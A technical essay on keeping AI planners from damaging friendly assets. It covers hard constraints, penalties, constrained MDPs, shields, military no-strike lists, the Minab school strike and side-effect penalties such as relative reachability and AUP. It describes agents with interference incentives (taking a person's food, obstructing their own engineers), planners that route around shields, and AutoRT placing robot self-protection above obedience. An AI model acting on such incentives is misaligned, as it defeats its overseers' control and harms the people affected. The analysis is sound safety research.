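Weld and Etzioni used a classical planner, which doesn't score plans. It takes a goal condition and a list of actions with their effects, and looks for any sequence of actions that makes the goal true. They avoided scores because a planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while one looking for an acceptable plan can stop as soon as it finds one.

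They added two kinds of constraint. The constraint dont-disturb(C) requires that if C holds for some object at the start, it still holds for that object after every action in the plan. This constraint overrides the goal. For the disk program, C is "this file is on tape, or it still exists", applied to every file, so the program may delete a file that has a backup. The weaker constraint restore(C) requires only that if C holds for an object at the start, it holds again when the plan ends, unless the goal contradicts it. A program that uncompresses old mail to search it would then have to compress it again.

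Neither constraint requires the planner to repair existing damage, so it can leave a relay station that is already rubble as it is. Limiting the constraints to new damage also prevents dont-disturb constraints from contradicting each other, since a plan that changes nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary constraints require something to be true over a period of time, and no general procedure can decide whether a set of them is consistent.

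The planner enforces dont-disturb while it builds the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect would break one, the planner has four possible repairs:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes that condition false first. If a convoy's jammers knock out a relay station only when they are on, the planner adds a step to switch them off.
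- Evade: the constraint can hold in another way, and the planner arranges that. The disk program copies the file to tape.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

For a document with no backup, disavowing fails because the file exists, and confronting fails because deletion always removes the file. The program therefore has to copy the file or leave it alone.

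The comparison takes little computation, since its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how many plans the planner would have to consider. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to build much longer plans, or keep it searching forever when no safe plan exists.

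To enforce a restore constraint, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. If it can't do some part of the cleaning, it skips that part. Suppose a restore constraint covers the relay stations and the planner picks the road that runs through them. If it can't rebuild them, it keeps the plan anyway, even when another road would have spared them. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this flaw. Reconsidering the road would fix it, but could lead to a search through every way of reaching the goal. They did not run into the problem in the cases they investigated. They attribute this to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible, but destroying a radio mast is harder to undo.

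Weld and Etzioni's planner also assumes complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, a world that nothing else changes, and actions with predictable effects. Plan C in the relay station example violates the last assumption because it has a 10% chance of losing a station. Fuel is also a problem, since every mission has to burn some. Weld and Etzioni suggest telling the planner to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least again means comparing all of them. Handling either risk or consumption requires numbers.

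### Prices and limits for relay stations

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty of λ points for each station lost. Plan A then scores 80, plan B scores 91 − 2λ and plan C scores 86 − 0.1λ. B and C tie when λ is about 2.63, and C and A tie when λ is 60. A designer could instead impose a hard constraint or an expected-loss limit, which caps the average number of stations lost.

| Protection | Plan chosen | Average stations lost | Score before any penalty |
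|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 2.63 points per station | B | 2 | 91 |
| Penalty between 2.63 and 60 | C | 0.1 | 86 |
| Penalty above 60 | A | 0 | 80 |
| Hard constraint: no risk to any station | A | 0 | 80 |
| Expected-loss limit of 0.1 | C | 0.1 | 86 |
| Expected-loss limit of 0.5 | B in 21% of missions, otherwise C | 0.5 | 87.05 |

The owners need only a rough estimate of what a station is worth, because any penalty from 3 to 59 points gives the same plan. But the penalty's effect depends on the other terms in the score. If headquarters later raises the value of success from 100 points to 1,000, the plans score 890, 946 and 914 before any penalty. With a penalty of 10 points per station, the planner used to choose C but now chooses B, by 926 to 913. Anyone who changes the mission reward therefore also changes how strongly the planner protects the stations, perhaps without realising it.

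The hard constraint is not affected by this, because it excludes plans B and C however much the mission is worth. The main objection to it is that, for the same reason, it would force plan A even if the extra two percentage points of success under plan C were likely to save a city.

An expected-loss limit lets the owners state how much loss they can bear without assigning a value to a station. Plan C has an expected loss of 0.1, so it just meets a limit of 0.1. If the limit is 0.5, plan C uses only a fifth of it and plan B, with an expected loss of 2, exceeds it, so the planner does best by choosing between them at random. If it picks B in a share p of missions, the average loss is 2p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives p = 0.4/1.9, or about 21%, and the average score rises from 86 to 87.05.

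The planner therefore still deliberately wrecks both stations in about one mission in five. Owners who agreed to lose half a station on average were probably thinking of accidents. They can prevent this random choice between plans by requiring every plan the planner picks to meet the limit on its own. Only plan C then remains, and the planner scores 1.05 fewer points per mission.

### The constrained Markov decision process

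The general model behind these limits is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second quantity to the standard model, a cost c(s, a, s′) for each step, which here is the number of stations lost in that step. If J(π) is a policy's average score and L(π) = E[Σ c(s, a, s′)] is its average total cost, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to L(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for stations and another for vehicles.

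*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) traces the foundations to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman showed that a finite problem of this kind has a best policy that does not change over time, though it may need to choose actions at random. The relay stations need this randomness with only one constraint, although the survey links it to having several. With a single constraint, some best policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies, a result that *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) applies to defending computer networks. *Minimizing Age of Detection for a Markov Source over a Lossy Channel* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture in a communications problem when no single policy meets the limit exactly.

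The usual way of solving the problem turns the limit back into a price. In the form that *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the planner looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(L(π) − d).

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers the total without bound, so no such policy can be chosen. If a policy keeps within the limit, the minimum total is J(π), reached at λ = 0, or at any λ when the policy uses up the limit exactly. Once λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the planner maximises J(π) − λL(π), which is the score minus a penalty of λ points per station.

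The multiplier λ is therefore the penalty that corresponds to the limit. For a limit of 0.5 it is 2.63, the penalty at which B and C tie. It is also the rate at which the score rises as the limit is raised, so allowing another tenth of a station would add 0.263 points. For limits between 0 and 0.1, the best policy mixes A and C, and the multiplier is 60. If the owners allow two stations or more, B is acceptable and the multiplier is 0.

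Even so, a penalty can't do everything a limit can. At a penalty of 2.63 points, B, C and any mixture of them score the same, so the score doesn't favor using B 21% of the time. A penalty can also miss a good plan altogether. Suppose a plan D scores 88 and always loses exactly one station. D beats C only if the penalty is below 2.22 and beats B only if it is above 3, so no penalty ever selects D. Under a hard constraint of never losing more than one station, D is the best plan available.

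*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an upper bound on the multiplier when some policy stays strictly below the limit. The bound is the gap between that policy's score and the best permitted policy's score, divided by the first policy's margin below the limit. With a limit of 0.5, plan A scores 7.05 points less than the best permitted policy and has a margin of 0.5, so λ cannot exceed 14.1. With a limit of zero, no plan has any margin, and the bound no longer applies. In the relay example, a penalty above 60 happens to have the same effect as the hard constraint. But if plan C's risk were 0.1% instead of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 6,000 points to rule it out. The required penalty grows without limit as the risk that the designers want to exclude approaches zero.

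Learning systems often find the multiplier by trial and error. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a method that raises λ whenever the current policy breaks the limit and lowers it when the policy doesn't. A simple version for the relay stations might start with λ at 0 and, after each round, add the number of stations lost minus 0.5. The planner picks B twice, which brings λ to 3, then C, which lowers it to 2.6, then B again. After that it picks C three or four times between one B and the next, and over many rounds B's share comes to the same 21%. The system therefore meets its limit on average over the training, but individual rounds break it by a wide margin. If engineers stop training at an arbitrary point and deploy the latest policy, that policy may be plan B.

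### Chance constraints and shields

A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event instead of the average loss. If the cap on the probability of losing any station is 10%, plan C is acceptable. If the cap is 5%, the planner has to use plan A or, where the designers permit random choices, choose between A and C with equal probability.

A chance constraint on losing any station does not distinguish a plan that wrecks one from a plan that wrecks ten. An expected-loss limit does count the stations, but it treats a 1% chance of losing ten the same as a 10% chance of losing one. That difference should matter a great deal to an army that can manage without any single station but would be helpless if it lost all ten. Such an army could use both caps, or put a separate and much tighter cap on the chance of losing the whole network.

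A planner that acts step by step must determine which actions will keep it within the cap from its current state. One method leaves the planner's score unchanged and filters its actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this filter, called a shield, as a run-time module that rejects or modifies unsafe actions before they take effect, and cites 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues as the standard source. The shield can remove unsafe options from a fixed set of actions, or replace an unsafe value of a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, with the nearest safe one.

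Formally, a shield assigns each state a set of permitted actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the shield should interfere only when necessary, so if the planner's choice is permitted, the planner carries it out unchanged.

Working out the permitted sets requires looking more than one step ahead. Suppose a convoy reaches a narrow valley whose only exit runs through a relay station. Entering the valley damages nothing, so a shield that checks only the next step allows it. The shield can then only hold the convoy in the valley or let it drive through the station. The original form of shielding avoided such traps by using a complete model of the environment, which designers seldom have. Later versions based on probabilistic logic don't need a complete model, but they look only one or a few steps ahead.

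Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) try to get both advantages in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. Their shield evaluates courses of action lasting many steps, such as driving to the next junction, and learns to estimate the probability that each will finish safely. In LogiCity, a simulated city, their agents trained considerably more safely than agents with a step-by-step shield and performed the task equally well. Because the estimate is learned, it may be wrong about the valley early in training.

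*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the older method of computing the shield from a model once, before training starts. In one of its test worlds, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the software removes actions according to a risk threshold that the user sets. In another, an opponent hunts the agent, and the shield is computed as if the opponent always makes the move that is worst for the agent. The agents did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture, so they could spend their training on the task. This is encouraging for friendly assets, because a planner should not have to lose relay stations to learn their value.

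A threshold on each action doesn't give the same guarantee as a chance constraint on the mission. If a shield permits a 1% risk at each of ten decisions, the risk over the whole mission can reach nearly 10%. A designer who wants 1% overall has to track the risk already taken.

Two other papers from 2026 build the shield from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* uses some of the data to find a region where the system can probably stay safe and the rest to certify that region. The resulting filter fits around any learning program. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* keeps updating its shield as new data arrives. The system has to try unfamiliar actions to collect data on which are safe, but some of the actions the shield permits for this purpose will do damage.

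A shield also leaves the planner's objective unchanged, so plan B still has the highest score. If the shield blocks only the road through the stations, the planner can still earn points from any other plan that gains time by harming them, just as the drone could by escaping its vetoes in other ways. If the shield fails, the planner returns to plan B. A penalty in the score does not have this weakness, which is a reason to use both a penalty and a shield.

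### When no plan is safe enough

The relay example gives plan A a risk of exactly zero, but every real plan carries some risk. A vehicle on the long road could skid into a mast, and a vehicle left in its depot could catch fire beside one. If the model includes such events, a hard constraint of zero risk forbids every plan, including leaving the vehicle in its depot. Plans can appear to meet the constraint if the model leaves these events out, but only because it treats a small risk as zero.

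Designers usually respond by setting a threshold for the risk of loss, such as one chance in 10,000. This openly brings back the decision about acceptable loss that the hard constraint seemed to avoid. Designers also need to state the period the threshold covers, because risk accumulates. A planner that takes a 1% risk of losing a station on each mission has a 63% chance of losing at least one over a hundred missions.

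Constraints can also conflict. Weld and Etzioni avoided this because their constraints only forbid changes, but many duties towards one's own side require action. Suppose a planner must keep every station standing and must get a wounded crew to hospital within the hour, and the only road that is fast enough runs through a station. The planner then breaks a constraint whether it drives or does nothing.

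The traditional approach is to rank the constraints. *AutoRT* (2024), a system for directing groups of robots, gives its robots a short list of rules adapted from Asimov's, but in a different order. A robot must first avoid injuring humans, then protect its own existence, then obey orders. The paper's reason for putting self-protection above obedience is that its robots currently need protection from people who ask for dangerous tasks. Because a robot is a friendly asset to its owner, this rule puts the protection of friendly property above the mission. *AutoRT* also removes Asimov's clause against allowing harm through inaction, citing the robots' limited agency and a wish not to bias them towards inaction.

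When every option breaks some rule, a ranking at least identifies the option that breaks the least important one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses how to verify that a robot chooses this "least worst" option. In its example, a robot predicts that a human is walking towards danger and considers several points where it could intercept them. It ranks the points by how far each keeps the human from the danger. An engineer can then check, as a property of the program, that the robot never picks a point when another ranks above it.

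If the planner strictly ranks the crew's safety above the stations, it will wreck both stations to reduce the risk to the crew by even one in a billion. Treating very small differences in risk as ties fixes this, but someone then has to choose another threshold.

### No-strike lists and rules of engagement

Armed forces have long written limits of this kind for people to follow. A no-strike list identifies places forces may not attack, and rules of engagement are orders about when and how they may use force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, describes how forces use the two together.

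Staff start the list from category codes in a central intelligence database. The codes cover hospitals, schools, dams, embassies, places of worship and many other kinds of site. Each entry needs a name, a code and coordinates, and staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack. So far this process resembles a shield, with the list as its set of forbidden actions.

But the rule has exceptions that depend on judgement. A school that the enemy uses to store weapons loses its protection, and the regional commander or a delegate can then take it off the list. Forces needn't wait for its removal if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms the military use and there is little time to strike. The method doesn't limit the right of self-defence.

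Under the 2015 instruction, rules of engagement could also set a cutoff value for civilian casualties. If the estimate for an attack exceeded it, the target became "sensitive", and the decision could go to a higher level of command. This is close to an expected-loss limit, except that exceeding it led to a further human decision instead of an automatic ban. Defense Daily reported that US doctrine dropped the value in 2018. It quoted Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who argued that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss how many casualties are acceptable. The Department of Defense maintains that its estimation process is rigorous. Holewinski's argument applies strongly to planners, because a loss with no assigned value counts as zero in the planner's calculations.

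Even if a designer had loaded the whole no-strike list into the relay planner as hard constraints, the planner would still have produced plan B, and the relay stations would not have been saved. The list protects civilians and others who take no part in the fighting, and a few things on one's own side, such as military hospitals and NATO property. To protect their own fighting units, US forces rely on identifying targets correctly, which includes tracking and reporting where friendly forces are. The Joint Chiefs also name risk to friendly forces among the factors a commander should weigh.

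Turning such rules into formulas also means settling questions that the wording leaves to people. The law of war separates distinction, which permits attacks only on military objectives, from proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A paragraph in NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) covers both the duty to attack only military objectives and the duty to minimise incidental harm. The United States declined to subscribe to it, arguing that the duty to minimise harm comes from proportionality and not from distinction. Officers from both traditions might act identically, but a programmer has to choose which principle the duty falls under, because distinction works like a hard constraint and proportionality like a trade-off against the value of the mission.

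*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes both principles as fundamentally difficult to assess, and so difficult to turn into constraints. No fixed ratio defines "excessive", but a penalty of λ points per casualty would set one in advance for every mission, including those nobody has thought of. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat casualty estimates as ground truth. An optimiser treats any estimate it receives that way, and will rank a plan with an estimate of 4.9 casualties above one with 5.1.

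Some recent proposals try to preserve this judgement. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) treats reaching the goal and obeying the law as separate properties of a plan, and lets the planner reason about plans that lack one or both. An operator could then see that plan B reaches the goal, breaks the rule about relay stations and scores 11 points more than plan A. An operator who approves B has at least accepted the loss knowingly.

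*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes writing rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as clauses that machines execute. Some kinds of engagement would go ahead only if a separate legal check for each designated officer returned "allow", so that one compromised component could not authorise force. The proposal is only a design, and its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue exercise. It aims to apply the commander's judgement at machine speed, but the commander would have to make much of that judgement before anyone had seen the case. The no-strike process has exceptions because cases turn out differently from what people expected.

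### Missing and mistaken entries

A planner that protects only the items on a list can still damage anything the list omits. *AutoRT*'s safety rules keep its robots away from living things, sharp objects and electrical objects, and forbid them to lift anything heavier than a book. None of these rules covers a glass vase lighter than a book, so a robot could follow them all and still drop it.

Listing categories instead of individual objects helps, because a new hospital is then protected as soon as someone records it as a hospital. Another remedy is to presume protection. The Joint Chiefs let commands add a site to the protected list before anyone has verified it, and require staff to assume that a school or clinic inside an enemy base still serves its protected purpose until someone confirms otherwise. A planner could likewise treat everything on its own side as protected unless a person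 has marked it as expendable. People would have to mark decoys, fuel and ammunition, and if they marked too little, the planner could do almost nothing. Other methods need no list, and instead penalise change in general or infer what people care about.

A complete list with a correct rule still fails if an entry is wrong. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The school was not a friendly asset, but the no-strike instruction places schools among its most sensitive categories, so the necessary rule existed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the details come mainly from officials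 who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

Those officials said the site was still recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst had noticed changes there and noted them in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies the system's central database as MIDB, where the Joint Chiefs also require no-strike lists to be kept. Checking the target against the list would therefore have compared two records from the same source and probably found no conflict.

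The Patriot crew in 2003 also acted on a false identification, but they had about a minute to check it, while people had years to correct the one at Minab and some of them had warnings. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the military's targeting software displayed alerts about old information and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Some staff also expected Maven, the AI-enabled system that helped prepare the target list, to flag stale records automatically. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed a fault in the software. So the false entry explains how the site got onto the list, but people decided to go ahead despite the alerts.

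A planner can guard against outdated database entries if its constraint accounts for their age. Under the 2015 instruction, commands are to use imagery no more than 90 days old when they estimate collateral damage, or 180 days with a waiver. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If 1% of military sites changed to civilian use each year (an invented rate), a record that old would have about a 7% chance of being wrong. A chance constraint of 1% would block the strike until someone checked the site again, whereas a database field that reads "military" would not. Records of friendly forces go out of date much sooner. A relay mast stays in place for years, but a patrol can leave its reported position within minutes, so a planner that protects the patrol needs the time of its last report.

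## Inferring protections that nobody wrote down

Researchers have also looked for ways to protect assets that nobody has listed. They have tried penalising change in general, treating the stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and having the planner ask people what to protect. Any of these methods could lead a planner to spare a relay station that nobody had mentioned. Most researchers developed them for household or factory robots, though, and planning against an enemy raises problems that those robots don't face.

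### Penalising lost options

The crudest general penalty counts everything that differs from the starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* points out that this treats moving a box the same as wedging it permanently in a corner. A designer could instead reward the planner for still being able to return to the starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* why this isn't enough. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, which can't be undone, so it gets the same reversibility reward whether it only breaks the eggs or also sets the kitchen on fire. A convoy burns fuel in its first minute, and after that the reward gives the planner no reason to avoid further damage.

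Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want other things done later in the same place. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, starting from the state in which it leaves the world. Each future task is to reach one particular goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. The value of goal i from state s is

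V_i(s) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps needed to reach the goal and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal two steps away is worth 0.81, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.35, and an unreachable goal is worth 0. The extra reward is proportional to the average of these values over all goals. A multiplier β sets its weight, and the researchers choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task.

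Suppose one possible goal is to get a message to a northern outpost. This takes two steps by radio if the relay stations are standing, but ten by courier if they aren't. Wrecking the stations therefore lowers the value of this goal from 0.81 to 0.35, and the planner loses reward even though nobody specified that the stations matter.

Rewarding an agent for preserving future options also gives it an unwanted incentive to prevent changes caused by others. If a person is eating lunch, the agent can get more reward by taking the food away, because future tasks that involve the food will be impossible once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. A military planner would have the same reason to stop its own engineers from dismantling a relay station that they want to move.

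To fix this, they compare the agent's world with a baseline of what would have happened by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. A hypothetical second agent starts from the default state and pursues the same goal, and the real agent gets credit only once both have reached it. The value becomes E[γ^max(N, N′)], where N′ is the number of steps from the default state. A goal that is unreachable from the default state now adds no reward, so the agent gains nothing by taking the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy does.

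In those environments the incentives match those of relative reachability, an earlier measure that several of the same researchers proposed. It subtracts the average of max(0, γ^N′ − γ^N) over the goals. Wrecking the stations adds a penalty of 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 for the outpost goal. Because the measure ignores improvements, a planner can't offset this penalty by making another goal easier.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas on small grids. The reversibility reward failed to prevent side effects when the task itself required an irreversible step. Future-task rewards without a baseline led the agent to interfere. Adding the baseline prevented both the side effects and the interference.

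### An asset the enemy would have destroyed anyway

The choice of baseline matters most when something will be destroyed unless the planner intervenes. Suppose enemy guns will destroy a relay station at hour 3 unless the planner silences them. The planner can do nothing, silence the guns, or drive through the station at hour 1 to save time. At each of hours 1, 2, 3 and 4, it loses a point if the station is gone but would be standing in the baseline.

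| Baseline | Leave the station | Silence the guns | Drive through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Doing nothing since the start | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Doing nothing since the start, checked only at hour 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing nothing for the latest hour only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the starting-state baseline gives the planner a reason to save the station. The owners would probably welcome that, but the same baseline also rewards the planner for obstructing its own engineers. The two baselines that assume the planner has done nothing since the start let it ignore the guns. Krakovna and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the agent did not cause the default outcome, even if it is bad. That is a sensible definition of a side effect, but a commander who wants the planner to rescue stations would have to specify that separately.

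If the check comes only at hour 4, the planner can also destroy a doomed station two hours early without penalty. The radio traffic lost in those two hours could be important.

The hourly baseline in the last row has a different weakness, which is that it can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline includes a broken vase by the time it hits the ground. Designers usually handle this by simulating the future after each action. Krakovna and colleagues show that this can still fail, using the example of an agent that opens its front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, even if it then closes it. After that, the breakage is part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to go back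 and close the door. A convoy that cut through its own side's perimeter fence would likewise have no reason to repair it. Measuring from the start preserves the agent's reason to close the door, because the door stays closed in that baseline.

"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. For a vehicle moving at speed, it could mean braking or holding the wheel still, and one of those may end in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline as given and leave how to choose it to later work.

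### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces goal states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where R is the stated reward, n is the number of auxiliary rewards and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total the agent could earn on auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent therefore pays for each action that changes what it could achieve on goals it isn't pursuing.

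*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the thesis that presents AUP, explains why random goals might help. Designers supply a reward, see what goes wrong and correct the reward, but the correction comes too late if the machine has already broken the equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one when the designers specify it. Unlike relative reachability, AUP takes absolute differences, so it penalizes increases in ability as much as decreases. It could therefore penalize a planner that saved a station by silencing the guns.

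The largest published test of these general penalties used AUP in SafeLife, the simulated world of living cells where the agent should leave the green patterns alone. SafeLife has billions of states, while earlier tests of AUP had dozens. Relative reachability would be hard to use there because a straightforward calculation covers every pair of states, which is about 10^18 pairs for a billion states.

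*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes a version with a single auxiliary reward. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress each view of the world into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize this reward. After that, it learned the real task with the penalty switched on, for another 3.9 million steps on most tasks. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm with no penalty.

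| SafeLife task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove unwanted cells | about the same | about 75% |

The benefit is real but varies by task. In two of the tasks, a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value prevented more damage than AUP did, though it also earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. A battlefield resembles that task more than the others because others cause so much of the change.

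The penalty weight λ had to be set carefully, because the agent became more cautious at five times the usual value and stopped moving altogether at higher values. The researchers mostly scored agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. AUP does not prevent damage during training, since the agent is still learning what to avoid.

The main gap for friendly assets is that relative reachability, future tasks and AUP measure only what the planner itself could still do. If the planner controls lorries that carry no radios, wrecking a relay station may not reduce its own abilities at all, and these methods don't count the loss to the signals unit that needs the station.

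### When the mission is itself a large change

A general penalty on change also protects the enemy's equipment, and how much this matters depends on how much the mission has to destroy.

The three relay station plans, A, B and C, score 80, 91 and 86 and lose 0, 2 and 0.1 stations on average. Suppose the planner also loses λ points for every installation destroyed, whoever owns it, and the mission destroys five enemy radar sites under any of the plans. Staying at home scores 0. The five sites subtract 5λ from every plan, so they don't change the ranking of A, B and C. Once λ exceeds 2.63, the planner prefers C to B, as it did when the penalty covered only friendly stations. It keeps choosing C until λ reaches about 16.9, above which all three plans score below 0 and it stays at home.

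With 40 enemy sites, the designer no longer has a good setting for the penalty, because no value makes the planner choose plan C. If the penalty is below about 2.17 points, the planner picks plan B and wrecks both stations, and if it is higher, the planner stays at home. The more the mission has to destroy, the smaller the penalty must be for the planner to act at all, and eventually it becomes too small to protect the stations.

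Exempting enemy installations would fix this example, but only if someone can say which installations belong to the enemy. Exempting the enemy's abilities is harder, because destroying a bridge stops the enemy from crossing the river and may also stop a friendly ambulance.

The enemy also affects the baseline, which is what would happen if the planner did nothing. In that case the enemy may overrun the area by evening and leave no working friendly stations, so the planner could wreck all of them after dark without penalty. A vase that would break anyway is a special case in a house, but in a war much of one's own equipment may be in danger by default.

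### Choosing whose future counts

*Be Considerate* offers a way to separate friends from enemies. Its agent earns the stated reward while it works, and on finishing it also receives an amount that depends on how well others can do from the state it leaves behind. With separate weights for each of them, the final step's reward is

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ Σ α_i × (expected future value for agent i).

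The weights α_i are called caring coefficients. A designer could give the signals unit a positive weight and the enemy a weight of zero. Suppose each relay station lost lowers the signals unit's own future score by 8 points, with no discounting. The planner then prefers C to B once the unit's coefficient exceeds about 0.33, and chooses A once it exceeds 7.5. This is arithmetically the same as a penalty of 8α points per station, but the 8 points come from what the unit does with its stations, so nobody had to list the stations.

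One experiment in the paper shows how little such consideration can require. Two agents in a small grid must each build a box, which requires a factory key, but there is only one key.

| Coefficient for the second agent | First agent's total | Second agent's total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | returns the key on its way out |
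| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | lets the other agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. A very large coefficient can be a mistake, though, because protecting one friendly unit too strongly can make another worse off. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone crosses it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the first agent walks through the garden, and with 1 it goes round. With 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too.

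A negative coefficient for the enemy would reward the planner for any reduction in what the enemy can do, including one achieved by cutting the water supply to a hospital. The paper warns that someone could set the coefficients to harm others. A coefficient of zero at least leaves the mission objective to determine what the planner attacks.

The designer also has to supply each party's value function, and the paper does not explain how to obtain realistic ones. Parties may measure value on different scales, such as messages delivered or patients treated, and the coefficients have to reconcile them. If the others' future values are negative, the planner may gain by never finishing, because those values are added only at the end. The paper proves that this cannot happen if the planner receives a negative reward at every step and does not discount the future.

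Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, take a similar approach with classical planners like Weld and Etzioni's. They define a goal side effect as a goal that another agent could reach before the plan but not after it. The designer lists pairs of agents and goals and gives each pair a weight. The planner then looks for the plan that blocks pairs with the lowest total weight.

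In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, for a score of 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and cleaning the right ones lowers the score to 1.

They also define a policy side effect, in which another agent's existing plan stops working even if its goal is still possible. The cleaned route scores 2 on this measure, because the raccoon can still reach the fountain but not by the path it had planned. This distinction is important for friendly forces because a supply convoy under radio silence may be unable to receive a new route, so blocking its road could stop it even when another road is open.

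Designers can leave the enemy off the list of agents and goals, so the planner incurs no penalty for blocking it. If they don't know what friendly units will want next, they can set each weight to the probability that a particular unit will need to achieve a particular goal. They still have to write the list, but listing units and their likely tasks is probably easier than listing everything those units depend on.

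In Klassen and colleagues' model, the planner finishes before anyone else acts. *Be Considerate* has a version for agents that act at the same time, but it assumes the others follow fixed policies. Neither model covers an enemy that adapts to the planner.

### The stated reward as evidence

The methods above keep the stated reward and add to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there, so it is good evidence about those situations but weak evidence about anything they did not contain.

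In their model, the true reward of a path is w·φ, where φ lists the path's features, such as metres of grass crossed, and w lists how much each feature is worth. The designer writes down weights w̃ for a practice world M. The probability of writing w̃ when the true weights are w is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward that w̃ would earn in M).

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The planner applies Bayes' rule to work out which true weights are likely, given the weights it received.

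Suppose a designer could have written either a plain reward with no term for relay stations or one that protects them. On a practice map where the short road runs through a station, the plain reward makes the planner drive through, which saves time worth 6 points. The protective reward makes it go round. If the designer values the station at 50 points, the plain reward is worth −44 to that designer and the protective one 0. With β = 0.1, that designer would write the plain reward only about 1% of the time, while a designer who doesn't care about stations would write it about 65% of the time. If the planner initially assigned equal probability to the two kinds of designer, then after receiving the plain reward it would put the chance that stations matter at about 2%.

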